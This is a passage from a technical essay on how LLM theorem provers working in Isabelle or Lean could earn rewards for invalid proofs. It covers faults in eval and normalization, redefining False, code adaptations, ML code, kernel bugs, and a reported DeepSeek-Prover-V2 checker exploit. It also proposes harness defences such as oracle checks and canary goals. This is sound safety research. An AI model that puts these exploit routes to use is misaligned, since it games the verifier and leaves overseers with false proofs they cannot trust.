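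*IsabeLLM* (2026), whose name differs from that of Hou's system only in capitalization, describes a more limited arrangement. The user writes the theory, in this case about consensus protocols. The harness builds it, finds the unproved lemmas, and passes them to a language model to prove. If the model fails, the harness tries Sledgehammer. The work is finished when the build succeeds with every statement proved.

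### The policies compared

The table uses "not stated" when the published description gives no rule. The code may still contain one.

| System | Isabelle release | What the model writes | What the check rejects | eval and normalization | Use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | Isabelle2021 | Proof sketch | Failed proofs, sorry, oops; axioms and oracles not stated | Harness tries eval; normalization not stated | Search and testing |
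| ProofAug | Isabelle2022 | Proof | Failed proofs; axioms and oracles not stated | Harness tries eval; normalization not stated | Search and testing |
| HybridProver | Isabelle2021 settings | Proof | Failed proofs, sorry, malformed text; oops, axioms and oracles not stated | Harness tries eval; normalization not stated | Training, search and testing |
| MiniLang | Isabelle2024 | Proof in MiniLang | Failed proofs; axioms and oracles not stated | No rule stated; APPLY accepts any tactic | Filtering of training data, and testing |
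| Isabellm | Not stated | Proof commands and outlines | Failed commands; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Search, and training of the ranking models |
| IsabeLLM | Not stated | Proofs of lemmas in a user's theory | Failed or missing proofs; axioms and oracles not stated | Not stated | Search |
| Becker–Mulligan tools | Not stated | Proofs and theories | Not stated | Not stated | Feedback to an agent |
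| Urban's formalisations | Not stated | Whole theories | Not stated | Not stated | Feedback to a language model |

Every rejected command listed in the table leaves a proof unfinished. Researchers evidently worried that a model would skip the proof, the easiest way to cheat and one any model can learn from existing Isabelle files. None of the stated rules concerns a finished proof that depends on an oracle.

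### Old releases

The four systems whose Isabelle release is known all use one from before April 2025, when normalization was repaired. Isabelle2021 came out in February 2021, according to Isabelle's website, and Isabelle2022 followed in October 2022. Xu and colleagues used Isabelle2024 with a version of the Archive from February 2025. These releases very likely contain the fault that was repaired.

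The eleven tactics don't include normalization, so they can't trigger this fault. A model could trigger it only by writing "by normalization" itself. ProofAug and HybridProver allow this because their models write complete proofs, and MiniLang apparently allows it through APPLY.

Researchers have practical reasons to stay with an old release. Luan, Sanan and colleagues, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, checked theories from older versions of the Archive with newer versions of Isabelle and found 12,079 incompatibilities across four releases from 2021 to 2023. In one case, Isabelle's developers had added a few harmless facts about the maximum of two numbers to the simplifier's rules. The method auto then simplified an unrelated goal differently and could no longer prove it.

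A benchmark can change in the same way. When Xu and colleagues moved the PISA benchmark to a newer version of the Archive, some goals had disappeared and 2,962 remained, so results on the new set are not exactly comparable with older ones. Jiang and colleagues kept the original miniF2F statements for a similar reason, although they had corrected numerous errors in the dataset.

All the releases in the table are recent enough to track oracles fully. A researcher who still has the accepted proofs could therefore count those that use eval by rerunning them and listing the oracles behind each theorem.

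## Could a prover in training exploit them, and what would stop it?

A model in training could earn rewards for invalid proofs through eval or normalization. How easily it could do so depends on what the harness lets it write. A model that writes only proofs needs a fault that already exists in Isabelle or in an imported theory. If it can also add definitions, it can reach more of the code that may contain such faults. If it can write arbitrary declarations, it doesn't need an existing fault.

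### The model writes only the proof

Suppose the harness supplies the theory, the statement and the code setup, and the model fills in the proof. The kernel then checks everything except the results of normalization, eval and other methods that use oracles. One of these results can be false only if there is a mistake in the translation, normalization's own compiler, an imported adaptation or the ML system.

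A model could exploit a fault in evaluation even if the fault doesn't affect the statement it was asked to prove, because an Isabelle proof can contain intermediate claims, and everything follows from a false one. In Isabelle2025, normalization could equate two different numbers, and a model could have used such an equation as the first step in a "proof" of any statement. A harness that only tries eval on the goals it is given runs a smaller risk, because the fault would have to affect one of those goals.

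How likely is a model to hit a fault by chance? Suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt in a million does. HybridProver's 16 attempts at each of about 2,000 theorems come to 32,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

In a hundred million attempts one would expect about a hundred hits.

Once a proof exploits a fault, training makes further exploits more likely. Suppose that, under HybridProver's rewards, one of 16 proofs exploits a fault and gets 1.0, while the other 15 have valid syntax but fail, and get 0.2 each. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces only the invalid proof, which is the only one above average. This is most likely when the goal is false or too hard for the model, because then no valid proofs earn the same reward.

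A harness that restricts a model to writing proofs must also exclude ML code from those proofs, since Isabelle allows ML inside proofs as well as between them.

### The model adds definitions and code equations

Many tasks require new definitions, and proving faster code equations may also help. Haftmann and colleagues call this kind of configuration safe if the code generator's theory and implementation are correct. A model would therefore still need an existing fault in one of these, but adding definitions and equations lets it choose the program that Isabelle compiles.

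Some faults appear only in programs of a particular form. The wrong Haskell code that Thiemann reported, for example, arose only from a case distinction with a single clause. If the library contains no function of the right form, a model can define one. It can also combine type classes, types with invariants and overlapping equations in ways that nobody has tested.

New definitions can also change what a statement means. *Competitive Proving for Fun* (Haslbeck and Wimmer, 2019) describes an automatic grader for Isabelle contests. When expert colleagues tested it, they found several ways to make it accept a proof of False. The simplest was to define a new constant, also called False, as True, so that the grader's own statement referred to the new constant. This did not rely on a bug in the kernel or the code generator, so requiring code_simp would not have prevented it.

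### The model can declare anything

Another trick in the same contest was to add a code adaptation that turned False into True in the generated program, so that evaluation proved False. If a model can write adaptations, eval's acceptance of a statement is no longer evidence that the statement is true. Normalization ignores adaptations, but a model with this much freedom could also state an axiom, register its own oracle or run ML code. Agents that write whole theories may have this freedom unless their harnesses restrict it.

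Breitner (2013) ran into the problem of ML code when he asked on the mailing list whether it was safe to check students' Isabelle homework automatically. Paulson at first saw no harm in ML code, given the LCF design. Makarius replied with a single line of ML that ran a shell command. Tjark Weber added that ML code can take over all communication between the kernel and the user and create "a perfect illusion of unsoundness" while the kernel is unaffected. It can also start other processes, which might alter the memory of the running Isabelle process.

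Paulson answered that it would take "a pretty clever series of UNIX calls" to fake a finished proof, and that a student who injected malicious code would be lucky to avoid expulsion. Both points are reasonable for a university course, but they are less reassuring when the prover is a model that makes millions of attempts and cannot be expelled.

### The Lean kernel fault of July 2026

Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes.

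The fault concerned nested data types, whose definitions use the type being defined inside another type. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to process them. A parameter that didn't occur in any constructor's fields disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-typed expression there was enough to derive False. Lean's front end, which processes what users normally write, does check these expressions, so the proof had to use metaprogramming to send the declaration directly to the kernel. The nearest equivalent in Isabelle is for a model to run ML code.

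The external checker nanoda did check these expressions, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated fault. The proof exploited both faults with an expression that Lean's kernel skipped and the old nanoda accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their fault a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda fault. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its code for these types is a port of the kernel's.

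The developers conclude that independent checkers still work, since the bogus proof needed two different faults. They are right, but a model rewarded by both checkers would be searching for such a combination. According to Lean's release note, the fault also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs. Lean's developers say that an earlier kernel fault, fixed on 22 July, had not affected comparator.

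Lean (2026) reports that version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues in September, which adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. It also describes a kernel fault that let through a bogus proof, which nanoda accepted too.

In each of these cases, the fault came up while people were using the models, sometimes to look for faults, rather than while a prover was training. The cases still show that models can help find mistakes even in a kernel, so a similar search of the code behind normalization and eval would probably find some too.

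### Has it happened in training?

The best parallel is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning on Lean. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) discusses a fault in the checking setup that the model had exploited. One of the model's accepted proofs was for a true statement, that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. But the proof left a step unfinished, using `apply?`, a command that searches for a suitable lemma. Rute explained in the discussion that the researchers had trusted Lean's front end too much. If Lean discards a theorem, the kernel reports no errors because it never receives the theorem. He had not seen the model's reasoning, and thought the model might have treated the step as legitimate.

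There seems to be no documented case of a model exploiting eval or normalization. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the published descriptions of Isabelle provers don't report which accepted proofs depended on oracles.

One can reply that models mostly use such methods legitimately. GasStationManager found native_decide in 11 of the published miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, another Lean model, and the one GasStationManager examined only counted the elements of a small set. Valid eval proofs of facts like 1529 mod 6 = 5 are surely far more common than exploits. If one accepted proof in a thousand were invalid, a benchmark score would hardly change.

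This is a good argument against treating every eval proof as suspicious. It is less convincing for training, which can make a rare exploit common. Thousands of legitimate proofs of easy goals don't prevent this, because a false goal has no legitimate proof to compete with the exploit.

### Provers built for good faith

Proof assistants were not designed for users who try to cheat. In a 2015 thread where Makarius compared the reliability of several systems, Weber wrote that Isabelle had evolved among people who "typically act in good faith". He argued that if someone claims an Isabelle theory proves Fermat's Last Theorem, no machine can decide whether it does. The theory may contain ML code, so one can't trust what Isabelle displays while processing it.

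The developers know about this and prioritize accordingly. When a user found that a proof could depend on its own result by using several threads, Makarius replied in *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy* that circularity hardly ever happens in practice but "might be a vector for attack" in theory. He had added some protection years before, but called this area unfinished.

Lean's developers make a similar distinction. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a discussion started by Hanson (2026), Henrik Böving says that everyday Lean assumes a well-meaning user and cuts corners for speed, while separate checkers exist for adversarial users. He suspects that Rocq has the same weakness.

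Rute is more optimistic. In the discussion with GasStationManager, he argued that one could limit an attacker to a small amount of heavily inspected code. Isabelle's LCF design already does much of this, since a model gains nothing from a mistake in simp or auto. But the argument works only if the harness excludes eval and normalization or checks their results another way. GasStationManager worried that current training rewards models for breaking the checker, "but when they do break the proof checker, we would not be notified."

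GasStationManager therefore suggested adding statements known to be false to the training goals, as canaries. An accepted proof of one would reveal a fault. False arithmetic goals are easy to make, for example by changing the last digit of fib 20 = 6765. Rute doubted that models would seriously attempt blatantly false statements, so subtler ones might work better. Researchers who discard every model that proves a canary could also end up selecting models that exploit faults only on other goals.

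### What a harness can do

The simplest remedy is to reject any proof that contains the words eval or normalization. This would miss approximation, cooper and real_asymp, which can evaluate without either word in the proof. It would also reject harmless proofs about an interpreter whose main function is called eval. Forbidding commands is more promising, because a submission can't change the code generator's setup without some such command, whereas one proof method can call another without naming it in the proof. Haslbeck and Wimmer blocked the keywords for adding axioms, running ML code and changing that setup. A list of permitted commands would be safer still, because the harness would then reject any dangerous command that its author had forgotten.

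Checking that a theorem's list of oracles is empty catches every method that evaluates through an oracle, whatever the method is called. Haslbeck and Wimmer's second grader used this check and gave no points for a theorem that depended on sorry or any other oracle. At that time, Isabelle could still fail to record a dependency on an oracle that came through a type class. The check works in current releases, but it doesn't detect axioms, and a submission that can run ML code might interfere with it.

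The main drawback is that legitimate proofs by eval get no reward. This may be a small loss, since the fixed list that includes eval added very little to HybridProver's results. However, the model may also have used eval in its own proofs. Separately, if a harness switches on quick_and_dirty to fill gaps, even a proof by code_simp could depend on skip_proof, so the final check should run in a fresh session without that option.

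The harness can keep the statement in a separate theory so that a model can't change it. Rute (2025) proposed this for Lean, with a checker that compares an untrusted proof with a reference statement. Haslbeck and Wimmer use three theories. The organisers write one with the definitions, the contestant submits a second with the proofs, and a third restates each proposition and proves it from the contestant's theorem. After the trick with the second False, Haslbeck and Wimmer added a command that saves the logical context before the submission, so that every name in the third theory has the meaning the organisers intended.

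This protects the statement but not the code setup, which a submission could still change before calling eval. The harness has to forbid such changes or use a precompiled computation, which can't run functions that the model defines.

A harness could also accept proofs by eval provisionally and check them with code_simp. It should replace the calls of eval inside the proof rather than only prove the final goal again. Otherwise, a model could reach a true goal through a false intermediate claim, and code_simp would confirm the goal while training reinforced the exploit. Replacing the calls also lets researchers detect a fault when code_simp reduces a claim to False after eval has accepted it. However, code_simp is slower, and if it times out, it remains unclear whether the claim is true. Methods such as approximation can't be directly replaced in this way.

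Researchers should also move to a repaired release. Isabelle2025-2, still the version on Isabelle's website in September 2026, has neither the normalization fault nor the fault with sorry. Upgrading breaks some old proofs and makes results harder to compare with earlier ones. It also fixes only known faults and doesn't protect a setup that the model can change.

Haslbeck and Wimmer run Isabelle in a sandbox or virtual machine, and several people recommended this to Breitner. It protects the computer's files, but ML code inside the sandbox could still falsify the verdict, so the harness has to forbid ML code there too.

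### Which fib proof earns the reward?

Suppose a harness combines some of these measures. It uses Isabelle2025-2 and keeps the definition of fib, its code setup and the statement in a fixed theory. The model writes only the proof, without ML code, and the harness inserts it into a theory called Submission as the proof of a lemma called answer. A final theory, with Haslbeck and Wimmer's command test, then decides the reward:

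```
theory Check
  imports Submission
begin

test "fib 20 = 6765"
  by (rule Submission.answer)

ML ‹
  if null (Thm_Deps.all_oracles @{thms Submission.answer}) then ()
  else error "answer depends on an oracle"
›

end
```

The proof "by code_simp" passes and earns 1. "By normalization" and "by eval" prove the same true statement, but each leaves an oracle on the list, so the build fails and the proof earns 0. The model loses little, because it can learn to write code_simp instead.

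Under the rule, proving fib 30 = 832040 with the original equations requires code_simp to apply about 10.6 million equations, 157 times as many as for fib 20. code_simp may well exceed the time limit, and the model would then get no reward for a true statement that eval could prove quickly.

The people who write the fixed theory can reduce this computation without accepting an oracle. If they include the proved equations for fib_step, about 1.35 million applications remain, nearly all for adding unary numbers. The library's binary representation of natural numbers, which is also based on proved equations, should remove most of those.
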